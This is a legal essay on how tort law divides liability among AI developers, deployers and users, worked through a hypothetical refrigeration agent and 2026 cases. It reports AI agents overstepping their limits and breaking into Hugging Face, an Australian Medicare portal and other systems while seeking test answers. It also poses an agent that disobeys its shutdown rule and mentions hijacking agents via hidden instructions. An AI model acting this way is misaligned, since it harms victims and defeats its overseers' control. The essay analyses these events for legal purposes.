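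On this reasoning the refrigeration deployer is in Boeing's position if the extortionist took over its agent, for instance by hiding an instruction in a message the agent read, because a system that can switch off hundreds of warehouses has to reject instructions from strangers. If the extortionist instead used the developer's general-purpose model to write an attack on the warehouses' own computers, the developer is closer to the fertiliser makers, but three differences weaken the comparison. The *Gaines-Tabb* court relied on the difficulty of the crime, and a capable model can supply the skill that most criminals lack. The criminal also doesn't need to alter the model, and a developer that sells access through an API can watch for attacks and cut the customer off.

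Developers also cannot easily claim that criminal misuse surprised them. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, notes that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in an attempt to compromise American government systems. Developers build safeguards to prevent such crimes, and if a developer builds them carelessly, the crime is the very risk that made its conduct careless. The liability of open-weight developers is less clear. They can no longer monitor or withdraw the copies, and the criminal may have had to remove the safeguards first, which looks more like *Arcadian*, but they know that people do remove them. The but-for test may protect any developer whose model was one of several the criminal could have used, although a court might be reluctant to excuse a careless developer on that ground.

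Some claimants accuse the supplier of aiding the crime instead of suing for negligence, but the US Supreme Court has made such claims hard to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism statute for letting the group use their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that the companies had treated the group much like their billions of other users. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun companies of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against the gun industry over criminal misuse, except where a company knowingly broke the law and thereby caused the harm. The Court unanimously held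 that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, and did not decide proximate cause.

Developers will cite both decisions, but neither is a ruling on negligence, which does not require that the defendant wanted to help the criminal. No comparable federal statute shields AI developers. *Taamneh* is more useful to them on the question of duty, because the Court saw no general duty for communications providers to cut off customers after learning that they were using the service for illegal purposes.

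### An agent that acts against instructions

In the last variant, nobody gives a bad order. The deployer's standing instructions forbid any shutdown without human approval, but the agent shuts down the cooling anyway.

If a human employee had done this at work, the employer would normally be liable even if it was not at fault. Gabriel Weil makes this comparison in an article about the intrusions described below, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), and adds that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now". An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the company would be vicariously liable. For the same reason, the company cannot shift the blame to the agent as an independent wrongdoer. The agent's disobedience is a product failure, and the deployer should have guarded against it with something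 firmer than a written instruction, such as a control the agent can't override.

California has written part of this into statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence. It expressly preserves other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The refrigeration deployer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can still try to show that the stock was already spoiled, that the developer hid a known flaw, or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of failure.

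The last of these is close to the defence that AB 316 forbids, and courts will have to decide where one ends and the other begins. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP, in a report republished by eNCA, that some courts would decide such cases by looking for negligence, as opposed to an accident that "couldn't possibly have been foreseen". But section 29 concerns the kind of harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry for AI agents, argues that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, especially now that companies have published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington made a similar point to AFP, saying that OpenAI might be able to rely on the lack of precedent but later defendants would not.

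### The intrusions of 2026

Calo had in mind a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's experimental models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Investigators at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of their findings. The agents were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had trained the models, set the tasks, built the environment, left off the safeguards it puts on released models, and was responsible for monitoring. It was both developer and user, with no deployer to share the blame, and Hugging Face controlled only its own defences.

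Control was more evenly divided in the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were meant to run offline. Anthropic trained the models, turned off the usual safeguards against misuse, and wrote the prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. Its testing partner Irregular supplied the environment, which did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither noticed, though Anthropic concedes that checks on either side could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

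Both failures look like but-for causes, and reaching real targets is the kind of risk that makes a hacking test dangerous, so neither company could expect to avoid liability by blaming the other. The victims might recover less because the models got in partly through weak passwords. Anthropic wrote that it was planning its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that is an engineering policy and would not settle each company's share in court. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a Claude model internet access on purpose. The institute made that decision, although Anthropic had trained the model.

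In June, another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that it was working on a health research task at the time. The Australian government controlled the portal, but OpenAI controlled what it told the government and took months to report the intrusion, as Kobie (2026) notes in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*. A late warning can itself be careless, but under the but-for test it makes a company liable only for losses that an earlier warning would have prevented.

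Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that the company would not sue for the time being, but others have. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a suit over the agents' attacks was already pending against OpenAI in September. On 16 November California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In early December that case, *People v. OpenAI Foundation*, was still in its opening stage, with no reported ruling.

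The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* anticipates the argument that the agents went rogue. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. If the allegations are true, an "unforeseeable agent" defence would be weak even without AB 316. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a problem every major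 AI lab has identified.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition statute and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares, so it will not test how a court traces a victim's loss through several companies. California wants court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but counting every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled would produce a far larger sum.

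Evidence that a company knew of earlier escapes makes the next one foreseeable, so a company that looks hard for problems creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of tort liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and thinks this is one reason regulation has to come first. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two victims it had reached had noticed nothing, so without that review there might have been nobody to bring a claim.

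### How statutes describe the human in between

Legislators writing frontier-AI laws have had to define when a developer's model counts as a cause of something a person did with it. They mostly use these definitions to determine which very large risks a developer must plan for and report on, and leave compensation to tort law. The wording may still influence judges.

| Text | Required link between the developer's activities and the harm |
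|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | The activities would "materially contribute" to the harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | The activities were a "substantial factor", the person's act was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated the harm |
| Illinois's HB 3506 | The activities make it "substantially easier or more likely" that the person inflicts the harm |

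California's SB 53 uses the loosest phrase, because a contribution can be material without being a but-for cause. The law has no special rule for harm that a human inflicts with the model's help, so an attacker's choice does not by itself take the risk outside the definition. In the fertiliser cases, by contrast, a deliberate attack could relieve the supplier of liability altogether. SB 53 does exclude risks from information that the public could get elsewhere in substantially similar form.

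The New York wording was much closer to tort law but stricter on one point, because it required the attack to be a *probable* consequence of the developer's conduct. A court applying section 34 would hold a careless developer liable even for an unlikely attack, provided that the risk of that attack was what made the developer careless. A mass-casualty attack is hardly ever a probable consequence of releasing a model, so a literal reading of the New York wording would have excluded most of the disasters the legislature had in mind. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's text.

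The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, the bill numbered HB 3506, uses a comparative test, "substantially easier," instead of causal language. The case of the extortionist who would have attacked the warehouses anyway, only more slowly, meets this test even though the model fails the but-for test. The clause also meets the objection in *Gaines-Tabb*, because it covers a model precisely for letting unskilled people commit a difficult crime. But the bill doesn't specify a baseline for the comparison. Almost any capable model makes some attacks easier than they would be with no AI at all, but if the attacker could download a similar model from somebody else, hardly any single model does, and every developer in the market could use the others as its excuse.

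## Joint and several liability, several liability and contribution

Suppose the claimants prove that the developer, the deployer and the warehouse company each contributed to the $800 million loss through carelessness. The claimants' own 20% share of the responsibility reduces what they can collect to $640 million. The deployer and the warehouse company are responsible for $480 million of that but have only $160 million between them. Whether the developer must cover the missing $320 million or the claimants go without it depends on which state's law applies.

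### Splitting the harm by cause

A court asks whether it can split the harm into parts with different causes before it applies any payment rule. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) gives the example of two hunters who fire at a movement in the brush and hit somebody. If one hits the victim's arm and the other hits a leg, the injury is divisible and each hunter pays for the limb he hit. If either shot alone would have been fatal, the death is indivisible and each hunter is liable for all of it. Many real cases fall in between, such as a waste dump where every company's barrels made the pollution worse.

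A party that wants the harm divided must prove that it can be. A federal court quoted this rule from the American Law Institute in *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation*, a 2009 ruling about a petrol additive. Suppose a broken door had spoiled some of the pallets in one warehouse before the agent shut down the cooling. The three companies should not pay for those pallets, but they would have to show which pallets the door had spoiled. If nobody kept temperature records, the companies would probably pay for everything in the building.

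The same question arises over the claimants' own fault. In *Gustafson v. Benda* (1983), the Supreme Court of Missouri told the state's courts to follow the Uniform Comparative Fault Act as far as possible. The act is a model statute that a national conference of state law commissioners approved in 1977, and the court reprinted it with its drafters' comments. The comments give the example of a driver who wasn't wearing a seat belt. That carelessness reduces the compensation for injuries the belt would have prevented, but not for the damage to the car. Likewise, if the warehouse alarms sounded only after a third of the stock had spoiled, ignoring them shouldn't reduce the claimants' compensation for that third. The refrigeration example doesn't make this distinction because it uses a flat 20%.

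### Five payment rules

Once the court is left with an indivisible loss and each party's percentage of responsibility, it applies its state's payment rule. The American Law Institute's *Apportionment of Liability* covers five such rules, and each can be written as a formula. Let *D* be the damages before any deduction for the claimants' fault, *c* the claimants' percentage and *s* a given defendant's percentage.

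| Rule | The most that one defendant can owe |
|---|---|
| Several liability | *s* × *D* |
| Joint and several liability | (1 − *c*) × *D* |
| Hybrid with a threshold | (1 − *c*) × *D* if *s* reaches the threshold, otherwise *s* × *D* |
| Hybrid by type of damage | (1 − *c*) × economic damages + *s* × non-economic damages |
| Joint and several liability with reallocation | *s* × *D*, plus a proportionate part of whatever the other defendants cannot pay |

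Under every rule, the victims can collect no more than (1 − *c*) × *D* in total, however many defendants they sue.

Section 2(d) of the Uniform Comparative Fault Act starts from joint and several liability but reallocates shares that cannot be collected. Within about a year of the judgment, a party can ask the court to declare another party's share uncollectible. The court then divides that share among the remaining parties, "including a claimant at fault", in proportion to their percentages of fault. In the drafters' illustration, a claimant with $10,000 of damages is 40% at fault and two defendants are 30% at fault each. One defendant cannot pay its $3,000, so the claimant bears $1,714 of it and the other defendant $1,286, a ratio of 4 to 3. In the refrigeration case, the uncollectible amount is $320 million. The developer's share and the claimants' share are both 20%, so each side bears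 $160 million.

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | User pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $160 million | $100 million | $60 million | $320 million |
| Hybrid with a 50% threshold | $160 million | $100 million | $60 million | $320 million |
| Reallocation | $320 million | $100 million | $60 million | $480 million |
| Joint and several liability | $480 million | $100 million | $60 million | $640 million |

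The deployer and the warehouse company pay everything they have under every rule, so the choice of rule affects only the developer and the victims.

### Where the hybrid rules draw the line

A 50% threshold gives the same result as several liability because no defendant reaches 50%. Even if the deployer did, the result would not change, because victims could claim $640 million from a company that has only $100 million. A threshold rule helps victims only when a defendant that reaches the threshold can pay more than its own share.

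Where the threshold is set therefore matters a great deal to a rich company with a small share of responsibility. In toxic tort cases, which concern injuries from harmful substances, Texas used to apply joint and several liability to defendants with a share of 15% or more. It raised that threshold to 50% in 2003, according to *Joint and Several Liability Reform*, a page from the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for such changes. In the refrigeration case, the developer would pay $480 million under a 15% rule and $160 million under a 50% rule.

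The developer's liability also depends on corporate structure. If the developer had sold the refrigeration agent itself, with no separate deployer, it might carry the combined 60% and cross the 50% threshold. It would then pay $580 million and the warehouse company the remaining $60 million. As two companies, the developer and the deployer pay $260 million between them, so the threshold gives a developer a reason to leave deployment to a thinly funded partner. Courts can sometimes add the shares together. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court held that the employer's 64% total crossed the state's 60% threshold. It could add the shares because employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, but an independent deployer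 is not the developer's employee.

In California, whether liability is joint depends on the type of damage. Until voters passed Proposition 51 in 1986, as the Supreme Court of California has explained, every defendant at fault was liable for all damages, including pain and suffering, however small its share. Under *Civil Code section 1431.2*, each defendant now owes only its own percentage of the non-economic damages. Joint liability still applies to economic damages, such as medical bills, lost earnings and repair costs. Suppose $100 million of the patients' $200 million is for pain and suffering. The deployer's and the warehouse company's shares of that come to $60 million, which is the only part of the damages that the developer would not have to cover for them. The victims would receive between $580 million and $640 million, depending on which debts the two weaker companies' money went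 towards. Proposition 51 would protect a developer much more in a case about psychological harm than in one about spoiled stock.

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart updated in June 2026, counts seven states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability and 29 with a rule in between. These labels are rough. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, a note by another law firm, counts 15 jurisdictions in the pure joint group. The Matthiesen chart describes the middle group as states with a percentage threshold, yet includes California, whose rule depends on the type of damage. It also lists Connecticut under several liability, although Nguyen and colleagues cite a Connecticut statute that reallocates uncollectible shares. Four of the chart's seven joint liability states,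 Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, keep the old rule that a claimant's own carelessness usually defeats a negligence claim altogether, so the claimants who ignored the alarms would do better in Massachusetts or Rhode Island.

### Contribution between the defendants

Judges originally refused to let one wrongdoer sue another for contribution. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer report that Alabama still generally refuses, so a defendant there can end up bearing the whole loss because the victim chose to collect from it. Most states now allow contribution. The model acts of 1939 and 1955 divided the loss equally among the defendants, so each of the three companies would owe about $213 million of the $640 million. The 1977 act divides it by fault, so the developer's final share would be $160 million.

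Under the 1977 act, a company that was jointly and severally liable with others for the same indivisible harm can claim contribution if it has paid more than its share. It can bring the claim in the original lawsuit or in a separate one. It can also claim against a company that the victim never sued, but must then prove that company was liable. Under several liability there is usually nothing to claim, because nobody has paid more than their own percentage.

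The time limit for contribution claims generally runs from the payment, not the accident, so a company may still face one after the victim has run out of time to sue it directly. The 1977 act suggests a limit of one year from the payment or the final judgment.

If the victims collect the whole $640 million from the developer, it has overpaid by $480 million and can claim $320 million from the deployer and $160 million from the warehouse company. It recovers only $100 million from one and $60 million from the other, so its net cost is $480 million. If the victims instead collect from the two weaker companies first, the developer pays $480 million, and its contribution claims for the $320 million it overpaid are worthless because neither company has anything left. The developer bears the same loss either way, and the order of collection only determines whether it or the victims must recover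 money from the weaker companies.

### When one company settles

Companies often settle before trial, and the court must then decide how much to deduct from the victims' claim against the other companies. If the deployer pays its entire $100 million in return for a release, a court can deduct either the amount paid, as the 1955 act provides, or the deployer's share of the fault, as the 1977 act provides. The two methods give very different results if the other companies are jointly and severally liable for the remainder.

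| Deduction for the settlement | Claim left against the developer and user | Developer pays | Victims receive in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount paid ($100 million) | $540 million | $480 million | $640 million |
| Share of fault ($320 million) | $320 million | $260 million | $420 million |

If the court deducts the deployer's share, the victims lose $220 million by settling, even though the deployer paid them everything it had. They would do better to refuse the deal, win at trial and collect the shortfall from the developer. The 1977 act also reallocates unpaid shares, and under its rules the victims would receive $345 million with the settlement and $480 million without it. This is partly because, after settling, they must absorb the deployer's portion of whatever the warehouse company fails to pay, as well as their own.

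Deducting only the amount paid creates the opposite problem. If the victims accepted $40 million from the deployer to settle quickly, their claim against the others would still be $600 million. The developer would pay $540 million, and the deployer would keep $60 million that could have gone towards the damages. The 1955 act therefore protects a company that settles from contribution claims only if it settled in good faith. The drafters included this protection because a company that settled under the 1939 act could still have to pay contribution, and so had little reason to settle. The Missouri judges thought that deducting the share was fairer and doubted that anybody wanted damages to depend on a judge's view of good faith. But the state's legislature had just chosen to deduct the amount paid, and the court deferred to it.

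Under the 1977 act, a company that settles can claim contribution from the others only if the settlement also ended their liability to the victims, and only to the extent that the amount it paid was reasonable. A developer that wants to settle the whole refrigeration case and then claim contribution from its partners therefore needs a settlement that releases all three companies.

### Whether a 20% defendant should pay most of the bill

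The usual argument for joint and several liability is that when one wrongdoer cannot pay, the other wrongdoers should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim. The developer carries only 20% of the blame, but its carelessness was a but-for cause of the entire $800 million. It also chose to supply the deployer and could have asked about the deployer's finances, whereas the patients had no say in who made the agent.

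Opponents reply that a company's wealth does not make it more at fault. The findings of California's Proposition 51, in section 1431.1 of the Civil Code (1986), state that the "deep pocket rule" had produced "a system of inequity and injustice" and threatened local governments with bankruptcy. Public bodies are especially exposed to the rule because they can be slightly at fault for many accidents and can usually pay. But if joint liability is abolished, someone still has to bear an insolvent defendant's share of the loss. Myers, in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona*, objects that when Arizona abolished joint liability in most cases from 1988, it replaced one unfair result with another by moving that burden to the victims.

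These arguments are stronger for some claimants than for others. The food companies that ignored their alarms carry the same 20% share of responsibility as the developer. Joint and several liability makes the developer pay three times its share, while those companies bear only their own. Reallocation leaves each side $320 million worse off. A patient who had no alarm to ignore would bear none of the missing money under the 1977 act, which reallocates it to claimants only if they are at fault. Reallocation seems the fairest of the five rules.

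Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that a right of contribution has no effect on how much care companies take to prevent accidents if courts set the right standard and know all the facts. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, sets out the proof. If the deployer is careful, a careless developer pays for the whole accident, so taking care would cost it less. If both are careless, they jointly pay for accidents that would have cost less to prevent, so at least one of them would save money by taking care. Both steps hold however the two companies split the damages. Golding then shows that the result can fail when companies know more about their own conduct than the court does, and that a right of contribution can then lead to better care. AI developers usually do know more than the court, because they hold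 the test results and the logs.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, compare joint and several liability with several liability for two firms that dump waste in one landfill. When the firms are solvent and liable only for negligence, they find that several liability deters too little, because victims cannot recover the part of the harm attributed to a firm that took care. That finding depends on dividing damages by the amount of waste each firm dumped. If a court divides them by fault, a careful firm owes nothing and the careless one owes all the damages under either form of liability.

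Their analysis of insolvency bears more directly on the refrigeration case. A firm with no assets has no financial reason to take care. Joint liability makes its partner face the whole loss, so a rich partner takes more care. A partner with moderate assets may instead decide that an accident would ruin it anyway and stop taking care. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, and it reaches more firms under joint liability because the bill is larger. If the developer were a start-up worth $200 million, it could pay its $160 million share under several liability, so it would gain from any precaution that reduced the bill. Under joint liability it would owe $480 million, and a precaution that cut this to $300 million would save it nothing. Joint liability therefore gives better incentives to the largest AI companies, but may give worse ones to small developers.

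Joint liability can also increase what a claim is worth. Kornhauser and Revesz take a $100 claim against two equally blameworthy defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability the victim can expect $50. Under joint liability the victim can collect the full $100 by winning against either defendant. If the two outcomes are independent, the victim has a 75% chance of at least one win and can expect $75. If the two claims always succeed or fail together, the victim can again expect $50. Kornhauser and Revesz find that joint liability discourages settlement when the outcomes are independent, because settling with one defendant reduces what the victim can win from the other. When the claims succeed or fail together, it generally encourages settlement unless lawsuits are expensive. The refrigeration claims lie between these cases, since one concerns the developer's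 testing and the other the deployer's missing approval step, but both depend on what the agent did.

The less blameworthy defendant pays more of the extra value. If one defendant is 25% at fault and the other 75%, with the same independent odds, their expected payments are $31.25 and $43.75. The first has a third of the second's fault but can expect to pay more than two thirds as much. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is better in general.

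Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases about generative AI, and 36% of those who passed the attention checks put some blame on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company that deployed the system. Some of this shift kept the remaining parties' shares in proportion, but in 27% of the responses the victim or user received more than a proportional share.

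Under several liability, shifting blame from the company to a poorer user would cost victims money. If jurors moved ten percentage points of the blame from the developer to the warehouse company, the victims in the refrigeration case would receive $240 million instead of $320 million. Under joint and several liability they would still receive $640 million. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly. They note that Nevada and Oregon keep joint liability for some environmental harms, though both otherwise favour several liability. They concede that their proposal would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim.

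Joint liability could also tempt jurors to find a blameless company 1% at fault so that the victim gets paid. The experiment found little sign of this. Among participants who learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off, 3.9% of responses crossed it afterwards, compared with 2.3% in the control group. But the participants were individuals answering a survey, not jurors who had sat through a trial and met an injured person. The researchers also leave the division between developer and deployer mostly to contract, assuming that both are companies able to negotiate. Such a contract doesn't help the victims in the refrigeration case, where the deployer runs out of money.

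### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is one of the few American statutes on how to divide fault for an AI system's decisions between the companies involved. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Its liability section, 6-1-1707, covers only claims under state anti-discrimination law in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about a person, such as one about a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Claims over the spoiled food or the injured patients would instead fall under Colorado's general tort law.

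In the act, a "deployer" is a business that uses the system to make decisions, such as a lender. The deployer corresponds to the user in the refrigeration example. A "developer" is a company that makes or sells the system. The supplier of a general-purpose model is a developer if it designed or marketed the model for such decisions, but not if somebody built the model into a decision system without the supplier's actual knowledge.

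The section requires courts to allocate fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. It does not create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". Existing law permits little. *Overview of Comparative Fault* (Collier, 2000) explains that Colorado replaced joint and several liability with proportionate liability in 1986. Suppose a rejected loan applicant wins $1 million, the court puts 70% of the fault on the lender and 30% on the software company, and the lender is bankrupt. Unless some exception in existing law applies, the applicant receives $300,000 from the software company and must try to collect the rest in the bankruptcy. However, courts cannot use the section to assign fault to the applicant where existing law would not.

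The developer is liable under section 6-1-1707 only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This is narrower than ordinary negligence law, under which liability depends on what the developer should have foreseen. If a company sells software for ranking sales leads and knows that landlords use it to reject tenants, a court could find that misuse foreseeable under negligence law. Under section 6-1-1707, the company could argue that it never intended or marketed the software for that purpose. The act preserves any liability that exists apart from the section, so courts will have to decide how far this argument protects the company.

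The section also makes contracts void if they indemnify a developer or deployer for its own part in the discrimination. Without this rule, a large software company could require its customers to cover its share, and the allocation of fault would have little practical effect. The rule does not apply to a developer whose customer used the system for an unintended purpose, provided the developer had supplied the documentation that the act requires. Developers and deployers may still buy insurance.

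The new act replaces one that Colorado passed in 2024. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the old act required businesses to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, assess the impact of high-risk systems and run risk-management programmes. The 2026 act drops all three duties and relies on notices, human review and existing discrimination law. The law firm probably overstates the change when it also describes it as a move from joint and several liability to comparative fault. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 act, which gave people harmed by a decision no new right to sue for damages, so it created no new damages that a developer and deployer could owe jointly.

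## How percentages of responsibility are set

Every payment rule starts from percentages of responsibility, which were assumed in the refrigeration example. In an American trial, the jury sets them, or the judge if there is no jury. With damages of $800 million, a difference of five percentage points is worth $40 million.

### What jurors weigh

Under Section 8 of the American Law Institute's *Apportionment of Liability*, the factfinder weighs the nature of each person's risk-creating conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intent to cause harm. The factfinder also considers how strong the causal connection is between that conduct and the harm. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act is similar, and its comments list more specific factors, such as how many people the conduct endangered, how worthwhile the goal was, and whether the person was reacting to an emergency.

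Causal strength depends on how remote the conduct was, when it happened, and how closely the harm matches the risk that made the conduct careless. It does not repeat the but-for test, because jurors assign shares only to parties whose conduct they already consider a cause.

These factors explain why the refrigeration deployer might get 40% and the developer 20%. The deployer gave an agent power over hundreds of sites without requiring human approval, which would have cost little, and the shutdown followed directly. The developer skipped tests at an earlier stage, on a model with many other uses. But if emails showed that the developer's staff had watched the model switch off equipment in trials and told nobody, its awareness of the risk could push its share above the deployer's. Section 8 has no formula for converting these factors into percentages, and on the same evidence one sensible jury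 could give the developer 20% and another 35%.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests grading each party in the AI supply chain by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the result was. He traces those intentions from the choice of training objective, through training, deployment and the user's prompt, to monitoring after release. Grading by specificity would give a smaller share to the developer of a general-purpose model, whose intentions are general by design. Hilbert lists how to divide responsibility among many contributors as a gap in the law.

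### Fault and strict liability on one scale

The claimants might sue the deployer for a defective product and the warehouse company for negligence. The jury would have to compare a defect with a careless act, which lawyers often call comparing apples and oranges. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after his car hit a barrier and its door came open. His family blamed the door latch, and the carmaker pointed to his own conduct, including his failure to wear a seat belt. The California Supreme Court held that juries could weigh a product defect against a driver's carelessness, because it thought a fair result mattered more than keeping the legal categories apart.

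The American Law Institute uses the term "shares of responsibility" because "fault" doesn't describe strict liability accurately, and "causation" wrongly suggests that an indivisible injury has separable causes. This term doesn't give jurors a unit of measurement, but in most cases they don't need one. A design claim usually depends on whether a safer design was reasonable, so jurors can compare the conduct of both sides.

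The comparison is hardest when a deployer is strictly liable for a flaw in the model that no reasonable check would have revealed, because its conduct deserves no blame. The Institute's answer is indemnity. A seller that is liable only because it sold someone else's defective product, without being at fault itself, can recover everything from the supplier. This avoids assigning a percentage of responsibility to an innocent party, provided the supplier can pay.

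### A driver and a carmaker

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

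McGee, the driver, had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Singleton Schreiber, the claimants' law firm, says the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla because the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to check that they were paying attention. The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% of the $129 million total is about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled.

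The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla's percentage of responsibility determined less than a fifth of what it owed. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025). Awareness of risk therefore mattered both in comparing Tesla with the driver and in deciding whether to punish the company.

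Percentages of responsibility only compare the parties with each other. If two drivers race through a town and kill someone, each may be 50% responsible, and both may deserve punishment. A party 33% responsible for a reckless accident can have behaved worse than one 100% responsible for an ordinary accident. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) misunderstands this in arguing that punishment makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

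The percentage also complicates limits on punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, objects that the $200 million punitive award is almost five times the compensatory damages against the company. The award is about 1.6 times the total compensatory damages of $129 million. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, so the cap would be $128 million if based on Tesla's share and $387 million if based on the total.

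The Chamber also objects to the verdict itself. The claimants argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was industry custom in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art at the time it was made.

Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending after the July briefs. The 33% finding could be overturned, and even if it survives, it won't bind another jury. It also doesn't show how to divide blame between a developer and a deployer, because Tesla was both.

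### Two social media companies

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a claimant known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, Newsday (2026) reported. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, which they divided in the same proportion. The jury voted 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages and apportionment, according to the Daily Journal.

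The percentages depended on which parties the verdict form listed. Jurors first used Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta to decide whether the company was negligent, whether it knew or should have known of the danger, and whether its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. They then divided responsibility on a separate *Verdict Form* on damages, which listed only Meta and YouTube and required their shares to total 100%. TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial, were not listed, and neither were K.G.M. or her family. If jurors had assigned a combined 40% to TikTok and Snap and kept the same ratio between the other two, Meta's share would have been 42% instead of 70%, and YouTube's 18% instead of 30%.

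Other forms list more parties. A *Special Verdict Form* prepared for a suit over Walter Huang's 2018 death in a Tesla had lines for Tesla and Caltrans, California's transport department, and jurors were to enter zero for any party they did not find at fault. In the refrigeration case, the developer would want a line for everyone who handled the system, including the host and any fine-tuner. Under several liability, each added party can reduce what the victims recover.

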